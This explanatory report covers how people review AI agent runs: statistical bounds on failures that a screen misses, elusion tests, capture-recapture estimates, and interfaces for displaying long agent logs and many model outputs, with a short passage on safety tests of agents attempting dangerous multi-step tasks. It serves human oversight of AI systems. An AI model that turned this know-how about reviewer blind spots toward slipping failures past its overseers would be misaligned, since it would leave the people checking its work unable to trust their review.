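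Showing that the screen caught at least half of the failures would require reading almost 16,000 unflagged runs and finding no failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid method, even one that picks each item based on the last, needs a number of readings proportional to the size of the pool divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. Here, a method that always passes a pool without failures would have to read at least 5,500 of its runs on average.

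Their own worked example gives a much better result. Software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as possibly relevant to some topic. Readers find 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 flagged ones, and none in a sample of 300 unflagged ones. With 95% confidence, at least 4,983 relevant sentences are in the flagged pile and at most 853 are outside it, so the software caught at least 85% of them. The result is better because a fifth of the flagged sentences were relevant, compared with 0.8% of the flagged runs. When failures are very rare, a sample can show that few runs are faulty without showing whether the screen caught most of the faulty ones.

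### Stratified sampling

A reviewer can divide the unflagged runs into groups, or strata, and read more from the suspicious ones. Suppose 8,000 of the 98,000 runs came close to being flagged, and three of the four missed failures are among them. A random sample of 1,000 from all 98,000 has a 4% chance of including at least one of the four failures. Reading 500 of those 8,000 runs and 500 of the other 90,000 raises the chance to 18%.

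Stratifying this way weakens the guarantee if the reviewer finds nothing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari bound each group separately and add the results. With the 5% risk of error split evenly between the groups, the bound rises from 294 possible failures to 720, mainly because only 500 readings now represent 90,000 runs. A plain random sample can therefore be better for ruling failures out, even though stratifying is a good way to look for them.

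Unequal sampling also makes raw totals misleading. If someone reads all 2,000 flagged runs and 1,000 others without missing a failure, they will find 16 failures in 3,000 runs, or 0.53%, but the true prevalence is 0.02%. To estimate it, the software has to weight each group's failure rate by the group's size.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have long dealt with this problem in lawsuits, where one side may have to hand over every relevant email from a collection too large to read. Software sets aside the emails that look irrelevant, and *elusion* is the share of these discarded documents that are relevant. Reviewers estimate it with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. Reading 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged runs was a test of this kind. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe their bound for unflagged items as a version of the elusion test, citing *The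 Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013).

In legal document review, a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" that followed. A two-point margin is too wide to be useful for a failure that occurs in 0.02% of runs.

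Low elusion also proves little by itself. Grossman and Cormack imagine a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant and a review that marks every document irrelevant. Its elusion is only 1%, even though it missed every relevant document. Similarly, a screen that flagged none of the 100,000 runs would have an elusion of 0.02%. Grossman and Cormack recommend converting the percentage into a number of missed documents and comparing it with the number found.

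The test is needed even when reviewers feel confident, because they can overestimate how much they have found. In a 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%.

Grossman and Cormack propose a fuller check, adapted from a court order in an antitrust case over broiler chickens. An expert reads 400 documents that the review marked relevant, 400 that a human reviewer rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded. The documents are in shuffled order, and the expert doesn't know which group each came from or what anyone else decided, because that knowledge would influence the expert's judgement. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, at most 0.23% of the excluded documents are. (This is 3.7/n, not 3/n, because their calculator leaves a 2.5% risk of error at each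 end of the range.)

For agent runs, the second group corresponds to runs that the software flagged and a person then cleared. An elusion test alone does not cover these runs, even though a reviewer with a 60% hit rate would have wrongly cleared about six of the 16 flagged failures.

### Capture-recapture

Two people who read the same runs separately can estimate how many failures both of them missed. Ecologists use the method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 failures and the other finds 10, and that six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first one's 12, which suggests a hit rate of about 50%. If their 10 failures are half of the total, there are 20:

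12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different failures, so about four remain unseen.

The estimate is rough. An overlap of five would make it 24, with seven unseen, and an overlap of eight would make it 15, with one unseen. A common variant, given in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. This gives 19.4 here and still works when the lists don't overlap. Software engineers use capture-recapture to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

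The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds if both reviewers see the same highlights. Suppose there are 40 failures and the interface highlights 20 of them. Each reviewer catches 80% of the highlighted failures and 10% of the others, so each finds 18, of which about 13 are shared. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The reviewers have found 23 between them, so they conclude that two remain when 17 do. The estimate is too low because the highlighting led both reviewers to many of the same failures, and the formula gives a lower total when their lists overlap more. Obvious failures cause the same error without any highlighting, since everyone finds them.

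False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If four of the first reviewer's 12 findings were mistakes that the second reviewer didn't share, the corrected estimate is 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13. Someone should therefore check the findings before counting them.

An interface can support this method by hiding each reviewer's marks from the other until both have finished, and by storing the two lists separately. The calculation needs the number of defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both (*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, 2017), and a single merged list of flags loses these counts. A team can also test the estimate on a batch with a known number of seeded failures. Researchers have done this for software inspection, using requirements documents with 15 to 29 defects put back in.

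Reviewers can use a related estimate to decide when to stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates how many relevant documents exist and ends the review once the reviewers have found a target share of them. Such estimators don't suit the usual procedure, in which software keeps choosing the next documents to read, so the method uses a new way of sampling. A cautious version uses the 95% confidence interval instead of the single best estimate.

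### Correlated runs

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. If the 300 clean runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and whether a failure occurs depends entirely on the task, the reviewer has seen only 30 independent cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 1%.

Most correlations are weaker than this. Survey statisticians approximate their effect by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, and the bound is about 5.5%. A batch with no failures gives no way to estimate ρ. Reading one run from each of 300 tasks avoids this problem if the tasks themselves are a fair sample, but it can miss failures that appear in only some attempts at a task.

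If a reviewer draws 1,000 runs at random from a finished collection, the bound on failures in that collection holds however strongly the runs are correlated, because the calculation relies only on the draw being random. Correlation does matter when the reviewer samples whole tasks or days instead of individual runs, or uses the bound to predict future runs. For example, a server fault may spoil every run from one afternoon, and a sample from the day before would not show it.

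Common causes can be especially misleading for tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies safety tests that start an agent at each step of a dangerous task and record whether it succeeds. In one example, a hidden condition holds in a share r of deployments. The agent succeeds at every step when the condition holds and always fails otherwise. If r is 1%, tests of each step in fresh deployments show a 1% success rate. Assuming the steps are independent would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing two steps in two attempts, but the actual chance is 1 in 100.

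A clean record also guarantees less if the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt than if it has to start over. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task in which an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The record supports this for up to 185 attempts at single steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

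### What an interface should display

A reviewer can't work out any of these bounds from a progress bar that reads "3,000 runs reviewed". The display needs to include how many runs people read, how they chose them, and what limit follows. For the triage example, with a reviewer who found 10 of the 16 flagged failures, it might look like this:

| | Flagged runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 |
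| Read in full | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| How chosen | All | At random |
| Failures found | 10 | 0 |
| Failures that may remain | Up to 14 | Up to about 490 |

The last row uses a hit rate of 60% and a 95% confidence level for each column. The interface should show the assumed hit rate, let users adjust it, and indicate whether it came from seeded failures or a guess.

Some legal software already does part of this by showing elusion as a range instead of a single figure (Relativity, *Project Validation statistics*). A count of possible misses would be easier to act on than a percentage, for the reasons Grossman and Cormack give. Sample sizes are also clearer than statistical labels. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that a sample with "margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level" is just a random sample of 2,400.

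The bound should apply only to the version of the screen it was measured on. If a reviewer finds a missed failure in the unflagged sample and adjusts the screen to catch it, the same sample can't show how well the new screen works, because the screen was changed to fit that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample, or a method planned in advance for repeated checks. The software could keep the old bound on record with the old version of the screen, and leave the current bound blank until someone reads new runs. It should also leave the bound blank when people opened runs because they looked interesting, since those runs can't be used to estimate a limit on failures in the rest.

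## How can one long run be shown so that its errors are found?

Any limit on missed failures depends on the reviewer's hit rate, which depends partly on how software displays each run. The simplest display is the raw log, which contains every message, command and tool result in the order they occurred. The reviewer then has to work out which lines matter and how they connect.

### What a log hides

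Suppose a manager asks an agent how much staff spent on train tickets in 2025, excluding refunds. The agent's log has 171 lines, including these:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9 | Two files list train tickets, bookings.csv and expenses.csv. Using bookings.csv. |
| 12 | Opened bookings.csv. Loaded 400 of 412 rows. |
| 31 | Kept train tickets dated 2025. 90 rows left. |
| 35 | No refund column. Treating negative amounts as refunds. None found. |
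| 58 | Total: £9,140. |
| 143 | Removed 3 duplicate tickets. |
| 171 | Final answer: £9,140, excluding refunds. |

The answer is wrong for four reasons. The agent ignored the tickets in expenses.csv, failed to load 12 rows of the other file, guessed wrongly how the company records refunds, and removed the duplicates only after adding up the amounts. Seven lines of the log contain evidence of these errors, but nothing sets them apart from the other 164.

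To notice that the agent removed duplicates too late, a reviewer at line 143 has to remember that the agent calculated the total at line 58, and then check that the agent never recalculated the total. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) explains that chronological order is a poor guide to such dependencies, because a tool call may use results from many steps earlier and neighbouring calls may be unrelated.

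The file expenses.csv is an option the agent abandoned. It had no effect on the later steps, so no later line mentions it. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents in their work, and all of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000.

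Line 35 contains an assumption, but it reads like routine progress. Only someone who knows how the company records refunds would stop there.

### The same run in two shorter displays

A process summary names the main steps and leaves out their details:

Open bookings → select 2025 train tickets → exclude refunds → add up amounts → remove duplicates → report total

Alternatively, a list of requirements starts from what the answer must satisfy and links each item to evidence:

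| Item | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Train tickets only | Met | Line 31 |
| Dated 2025 | Met | Line 31 |
| Refunds excluded | Met | Line 35 |
| Assumption: refunds appear as negative amounts | Not checked | Line 35 |

Each display makes a different fault easy to see:

| Fault | Log | Process summary | Requirements list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored expenses.csv | Line 9 | Hidden | Hidden |
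| Lost 12 rows | Line 12 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Guessed how refunds appear | Line 35 | Hidden | Listed as an assumption |
| Removed duplicates too late | Lines 58 and 143 | Visible in the order of steps | Hidden |

Neither short display shows the missing rows. "Open bookings" describes what the agent tried to do but not what came back, and the list has no item requiring every row to load. The list also marks the refunds "Met" because the agent's own record supports this. Adding "every row loaded" and "every ticket file used" would fix this list, but someone has to think of those items beforehand.

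### How well people check an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent carries out tasks in a web browser. Magentic-UI's standard display lists the agent's plan, actions and summaries beside screenshots of the browser.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Among the attempts that finished, the results were wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the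 family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

The failed pizza order had a different cause. The participant believed the log, according to which the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge finished answers. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The *citation* display briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The *specification* listed the task's requirements, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. The full log was available beside all three.

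| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People using the specification did best, but they also took over two minutes longer. They went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display, so some of the specification's advantage may come from the extra reading. Each display had its own three tasks, and one set may have been easier. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

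In the third study, the specification was built into the log. Clicking on a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon marked it as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

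| Measure | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, compared with 35 with the standard one. The published averages imply that they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, and that the gain came from rejecting no right answers with the new display instead of two. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display that there wasn't one.

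These effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The −0.65 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display may not have sped up error-finding. The interval for the increase in confidence is 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed any difference in accuracy.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

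In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Checking the plan this way can reveal a missing step, and one participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child. But it can't reveal that the agent carried out a sensible step badly. In the train example, a careful person would exclude refunds, so a reviewer who sees "Exclude refunds" in a flowchart has little reason to open line 35.

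Screenshots also persuaded some participants to accept wrong answers, because there was one for every criterion they could think of. Several participants didn't look at all the screenshots when there was more than one. In the final interface, the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log supported it, even if the log was wrong, and they suggest that a column of green ticks might have raised people's confidence.

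Removing the process altogether also made the specification feel disconnected from what the agent had done, and one person described its context as "very torn apart". A list of every action overwhelmed people, but a summary hid the errors. The final interface linked the list and the summary, which made the detail quicker to reach but didn't help people reject more wrong answers.

A graph can help people find errors when it keeps the details on screen. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked a model's solutions to school maths problems for wrong steps. Those who read plain text detected 73.5% of errors, while those who saw the solution as a graph detected 85.6%. The graph's nodes held values and its links were the operations, so a wrong number was visible. Magentic-UI's flowchart,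 by contrast, only named the actions.

The graph probably accounts for only part of the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues broke the text into steps, color-coded the values and included a summary of the problem, detection rose to 80.6%, and that rise was more than half of the improvement. The solutions had only four to seven steps, and 450 of the 500 in the pool contained an error. A graph that kept every value from a run of several hundred steps would be about as hard to read as the log, and its reviewer would have much less reason to expect an error.

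### Finding facts in a run

Visual displays have helped more when people look up what happened. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about long runs, such as how an agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the AgentGUI interface, which separates these kinds of information into tabs, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people answered 84% of such questions correctly with a visual display and 8% with a command-line viewer. However, everyone used the two in the same order, and the questions may have favored visual search.

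*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain among 20 people who answered questions about coding agents' runs. Those with a graph of the agent's actions were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 100 seconds for those with the agent's ordinary log. The graph shows failed actions in red, but nothing would be red in the train example because every command succeeded.

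Looking things up is still useful in review, because someone who suspects that the agent missed some rows can confirm it much faster with a good display. But these studies gave participants the questions to answer, and a reviewer with a finished run has to think of them.

### Separating claims from results

Several tools reorganize the log, and they differ in which relationships they make visible. IBM's Agent Trajectory Explorer changes the log least. It divides a run into turns and shows the agent's thought, its action and the resulting observation in different styles (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Agent Trajectory Explorer*). Users can mark a thought or action as good or bad, or switch to the raw text. This layout puts what the agent intended next to what it got back, so "opened bookings.csv" would appear beside "400 of 412 rows". But the turns remain in chronological order, so a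 dependency between turns 12 and 90 is no easier to see. Desmond and colleagues report no test with users.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts for agents the kind of debugger that lets programmers pause a program at a chosen point, called a breakpoint, and then advance it one step at a time. Developers can pause an agent before and after each call to the model or to a tool, and can intervene live by editing a message during the pause. They can also step through a finished run. The screen shows exchanges with the model in one column and exchanges with tools in another. A second language model condenses each event into a sentence, and a click opens the full text. After every tool call, the software saves the code the agent is working on and displays what changed.

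Hutter and Pradel compared six people using AgentStepper with six who read the raw logs in a code editor. The groups scored almost the same on questions about what an agent had done, 67% with AgentStepper and 64% without. But when people had to find a bug in the program that runs the agent, they succeeded in six of ten attempts with AgentStepper and in two of twelve with the logs.

Part of the gap comes from one of those bugs, in which the agent tried to edit a file and the tool reported success, but the file didn't change. The log showed the success message, but participants using AgentStepper could see that the code was the same as before. The pizza order went wrong for the same reason, because the participant checked only the log, which didn't match the shopping cart. A display that records the state of the file or cart after each step can expose such a mismatch, but a better summary of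 the log can't. The 12 experienced users of coding agents interviewed by Yan and colleagues also distrusted summaries that an agent had written about its own work without evidence.

### Showing dependencies

A provenance graph shows where each result came from. In AgentTrails, each node is either a tool call or a piece of data, such as a file or a returned value. Links connect each call to the data it produced and each piece of data to the later calls that used it.

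Logs rarely record these links, so the software has to reconstruct them. It collects identifiers, such as filenames and web addresses, from every tool's response. If one of them appears in the input to a later call, the software links the two. It treats weaker clues, such as a value that appears in both the response and the later input, as candidate links. A language model then proposes corrections to the graph, and the software rejects any that would make a call depend on something that happened after it. The software also keeps exact and inferred links separate, so a reviewer can tell which are guesses.

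Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on a physics problem about the energy levels of an imaginary kind of hydrogen atom. Several constants feed into one intermediate value, which feeds into two energy calculations that determine the final answer. A reviewer who found a mistake in the intermediate value could follow the links to everything it affected. In the train example, the reported total would be linked to the table that still had duplicates, and no later step would be linked to the cleaned table.

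A missing link, though, can mean either that the agent never used the cleaned table or that the software failed to detect that it did. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 true dependencies in ten runs by hand to measure how often the software misses one, but they haven't finished the evaluation or tested the tool with users. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave a similar graph of a scientific agent's work an average rating of 4.43 for interpretability and gave the raw logs and code 2.51 for usability. Because these ratings measure different qualities, the gap between them doesn't show how much the graph helped.

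### Showing abandoned options

Atlas is a workspace for people who return to a long research run after it has finished. Suh and colleagues say these people need to understand the run at three levels: the *goal* level (what the run was for), the *decision* level (what the agent chose and what it set aside), and the *artifact* level (what it produced, such as hypotheses, experiments and the papers it collected). They say a log puts all of this in one sequence, so the reader has to connect the levels.

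Atlas displays the decisions as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn by the agent. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred and ruled out, with reasons. Clicking a node opens a card that explains what the agent did, how the step was meant to serve the goal, and what resulted. A user who doubts a finding can trace it back to the experiment and then to the decision to run that experiment. Atlas can also show the artifacts as a list, timeline, table, plot, graph or set of clusters.

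In a test of Atlas, 14 researchers each submitted two questions from their own work. An agent spent about 84 minutes on each question, and the average run contained 170 artifacts, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out options. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The chat log also included the abandoned options, but the researchers often failed to find them there.

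Participants rated how clearly they could see the agent's decisions on a seven-point scale, and the median was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window. Median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Eight participants used the abandoned branches as a list of things to try next, but three found it easier to keep their place in the chat window.

All of these outcomes are self-reported. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether participants understood the decisions correctly or caught more errors. The rise in confidence among Magentic-UI's users is a reason for caution, because people can feel better informed without becoming more accurate. The one concrete case of a caught error comes from one of six participants who went on using Atlas for about a week. This participant had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had worked, but the tree showed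 that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

The tree also depends on what the agent reports about its own choices. When the agent picks a direction, its instructions tell it to name two or three deferred alternatives unless only one path is plausible. Some branches may therefore be options it never seriously considered. Choices it made without treating them as choices, like the sample limit of 20, may not appear at all. In the train example, expenses.csv would probably get a branch because the agent mentioned it at line 9, but the 12 missing rows would not.

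Even an accurate account of a run leaves out the searches the agent never made. Every participant in the final Magentic-UI study thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, and several wanted a search engine to check whether it had missed something. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that displays could include sources the agent didn't investigate and information it looked for but couldn't find. Showing some of this requires evidence from outside the log. If line 12 had read only "Opened bookings.csv", a reviewer would have had to count the rows in the file itself to find the missing rows.

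## How can many answers to one prompt be compared?

Reading one run closely tells a reviewer little about what the next run of the same prompt would contain, and people often forget this. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang et al., 2026) cites a study of prompt writing in which people "over-generalized from single data points". Some stopped after a prompt worked once, and others dropped a promising prompt after one failure. Reviewers also can't tell from a single answer what a model repeats. Many models favor the name "Elara Voss" when asked for an invented character, but someone who reads only one story has no reason to find the name odd.

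Generating more answers helps reveal rare faults. A fault that affects 2% of answers has an 18% chance of appearing at least once among ten answers and an 87% chance among 100. The reader then has to notice a faulty answer among many that look almost the same.

Suppose that someone asks a model six times how far away the Moon is:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Moon is about 384,000 km from Earth. |
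| 2 | The Moon is roughly 384,000 km away. |
| 3 | The Moon orbits about 384,000 km from Earth. |
| 4 | The Moon is about 348,000 km from Earth. |
| 5 | The Moon lies around 384,000 km away. |
| 6 | The Moon is about 384,000 km away. |

Answer 4 is wrong because two digits are swapped. A careful reader will probably catch this among six short answers, but the display matters much more when there are sixty long ones.

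### Three ways to show alternatives

*Visual Comparison for Information Visualization* (Gleicher, Albers and colleagues, 2011) surveyed tools for comparing complex objects and found that all of them combined three basic designs. *Juxtaposition* puts the objects next to each other, as the table above does. *Superposition* puts them in the same space, like two lines on one chart. *Explicit encoding* computes the relationship between them and shows it. For the Moon answers, superposition could print the shared words once and branch wherever the answers differ. Explicit encoding could count how often each distance appears: 384,000 five times and 348,000 once.

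Juxtaposition is the most common design. L'Yi, Jo and Seo found it in 106 of 245 examples from 127 papers (*Comparative Layouts Revisited*, 2020). It leaves each object intact, but the reader has to remember one while looking at another, so small differences are easy to miss. Putting matching parts next to each other helps. For example, people compare two bars better when they are side by side than when they are in separate charts. The equivalent for text would be a column of only the six distances, which would make the odd one easy to see but remove the sentences around it.

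Superposition also brings small differences close together, but it becomes cluttered and suits only objects that are already similar. Explicit encoding saves the reader the work of comparing, but Gleicher points out in *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* that the designer has to know which relationship to show. For example, a count of distances is useful only if someone suspected that the distances might differ.

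More than half of the examples that L'Yi and colleagues collected compare just two items, and Gleicher notes that many designs for two don't work even for three. For larger sets, he describes three strategies: scan the items in order, select a subset, or summarize them. Scanning works best when the most important items come first. Selecting a subset leaves the rest unread, while a summary covers every item but can leave out important details.

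Designers built interfaces for many alternatives long before language models. Design Galleries (Marks and colleagues, 1997) tried many settings for a computer graphic, such as the positions of its lights, and arranged a varied selection of the results for the user to browse. In 2004, Terry and colleagues built an image editor in which people could develop several versions of a picture at once. Lunzer and Hornbæk (2008) used the term "subjunctive interfaces" for software that lets people set up, view and adjust several scenarios in parallel. In these systems, alternatives differ because a person or the software changed a setting. A language model gives different answers even when the prompt and settings stay the same, and people can't compare paragraphs at a glance as they can thumbnails.

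### Reading tens to hundreds of answers

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, call the range from tens to hundreds of answers the *mesoscale*. It lies between the one or two answers people see in a chat window and the thousands that annotators label. They interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models, all of whom read outputs by hand. Many pasted the outputs into spreadsheets, and one start-up founder printed a thousand and read them all.

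Gero and colleagues' software keeps the full text of every answer and marks similarities and differences between them. One feature, *exact matches*, colors recurring phrases of three or more words. Another, *unique words*, highlights the five words that most distinguish each answer from the others. A third, *positional diction clustering*, groups sentences that share many words and appear at about the same place in their answers. The software can show these groups in two ways. The grid view keeps the answers whole and gives sentences from the same group the same color. The interleaved view lists the sentences in a group one under another and grays out any word that matches the word directly above it.

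Under the published rules, all six Moon answers would fall into one group, because answer 4 shares seven of its eight words with answer 1. The grid view would therefore give them all the same color, which could encourage a reader to skip the incorrect one. One participant in a study of the software said of sentences in a familiar color, "then I didn't read the sentence completely". In the interleaved view, if answer 4 came directly below answer 1, every word in it would be gray except 348,000, which could expose the error.

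Gero and colleagues tested the software with 24 graduate students, who also used a plain list with collapsible groups. In one task, the students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. The new features made no measurable difference to their success or speed, probably because nine short emails are easy to read in full. In the other task, students had ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed significantly more differences with the new software and said it made the task easier.

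They also worked longer, 9.7 minutes on average compared with 8.8 for the list, and people who spent more time listed more differences. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The measure was the number of differences people wrote down, so it doesn't show how many were real.

Gero and colleagues also observed eight groups or individuals using the software for their own work. One participant, who was writing a prompt for journalistic feedback, had hesitated to look at many answers at once. After viewing 50, the participant found that the prompt had failed once, and a single malformed answer would break the web application it was for. Another participant, who was studying answers about history, used the exact-match colors in reverse, looking for unusual content in the uncolored text.

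The features worked less well when answers varied too much or too little. The clustering found nothing to highlight in one participant's stories and poems, and it highlighted so much in other material that the groups were hard to tell apart. A participant with a legal task found the interleaved sentences hard to interpret without their context and couldn't imagine reading more than 20 answers at a time. Gero and colleagues say few of their tasks focused on finding outliers, so their results are stronger evidence about seeing general patterns than about catching rare failures.

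### Merging answers into one graph

GROVE, the system that Reif and colleagues built, continues this work but uses superposition. It merges the answers into one graph, which a person reads from left to right. The graph is built in four steps:

1. The software splits each answer into words, or into phrases or sentences if the user prefers, and links them in order to form a chain.
2. It compares words across the chains using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can measure similarity in meaning. For very common words such as "the", it compares the neighboring words instead.
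3. It subtracts a penalty for distance, equal to the difference between the two words' positions divided by 20. It merges the words if the remaining score is above a threshold, initially 0.5, unless the merger would create a loop.
4. It collapses any stretch without branches into a single node.

Each node's size is proportional to the number of answers that contain it. Common words appear near the middle of the screen and rare ones towards the edges. One slider fades nodes that appear in few answers, and another changes the merging threshold. Clicking a node highlights the answers that contain it, in the graph and in a list of the original texts.

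Merging lets a reader follow the links from the start of one answer to the end of another and read a sentence the model never wrote. To prevent this, GROVE draws each answer as its own continuous line. Reif and colleagues had also tried a word tree, which branches wherever answers diverge, but a tree can't show that two answers later return to the same wording.

### How the odd answer shrinks

If GROVE merged only identical words, the Moon answers would form this graph:

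| Part of the sentence | Nodes, with the number of answers in each |
|---|---|
| Subject | The Moon (6) |
| Verb | is (4), orbits (1), lies (1) |
| Qualifier | about (4), roughly (1), around (1) |
| Distance | 384,000 (5), 348,000 (1) |
| Unit | km (6) |
| Ending | from Earth (3), away (3) |

The wrong number is now one of the smallest nodes, a fifth the size of the right one. Four other nodes are equally small, and all four show harmless differences in wording. Fading the rare nodes makes the main pattern clearer, but it fades the error along with "orbits" and "roughly".

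Merging by meaning could hide the error. A user might reasonably lower the threshold so that "about", "roughly" and "around" become one node. The two distances are both the fifth word of their sentences, so no distance penalty keeps them apart. If the embedding model rates them as similar enough, they will merge into a single node that contains all six answers. Numbers don't always merge. When Reif and colleagues graphed a model's answers to a request for a random number between 1 and 100, favorites such as 37 and 47 remained visible. They add that a count or histogram is often clearer for numbers.

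Generating more answers would make the wrong number less prominent. If one answer in 60 had the error, the wrong number's node would be 1/59 the size of the correct one's. A reviewer could check the small nodes first, but most of them would show unusual wording rather than errors. If the model had transposed the digits in five answers out of six, the correct distance would have had the small node.

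### What people judge better with a graph

Reif and colleagues ran three online experiments comparing the graph with a plain scrolling list. Participants imagined designing a fantasy game and worked with short descriptions of monsters and places. Everyone used both displays, with different material in each.

In the first experiment, 47 people saw pairs of output sets from the same prompt at slightly different temperatures and judged which set was more varied. In the second, 44 people answered questions about 20 outputs from one prompt, such as which name appeared most often. In the third, 40 people saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions about how the sets differed, such as which prompt had probably produced a particular sentence.

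| Task | People in the comparison | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which set is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points | 3 to 21 |
| Answer questions about one set | 26 | List | 5.7 points | 1.5 to 9.8 |
| Identify differences between two sets | 40 | List | 10 points | 4 to 16 |

The first two comparisons exclude people who ran out of time with one of the displays, 11 in the first and 18 in the second, so the second result is based on little more than half of its participants. In the first experiment, the higher-temperature set also counted as the more varied one, although other factors affect variety too. People in that experiment answered each question about 11 seconds faster with the graph, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

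In the third experiment, the list did better on questions about the frequency of names, matching phrases and percentages. This is surprising, because node size is meant to show frequency. The list may have done better because a name's mentions can be split across several nodes, and the reader then has to add them up.

Looking for a rare failure is more like answering these detailed questions than judging variety. It is especially similar to one question in the second experiment, where people had to pick out an output that the prompt could not have produced. But the published accuracy figure covers all of that experiment's questions together.

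In all three experiments, people said the graph was better for understanding the range and distribution of the outputs, but in two of them they answered more questions correctly with the list.

Reif and colleagues recommend using the graph to see the overall pattern and the list to check details. GROVE contains both, and most participants liked the idea of a combined interface, but the experiments tested the two displays separately. A combined display could still lead people to rely on the graph when they should read the list.

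### Evidence from hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters face a similar choice between a summary and individual cases. They can draw many possible tracks for a hurricane, or summarize them as a cone that widens for later times in the forecast. The cone shows where the center of the storm may go, not how big the storm will be.

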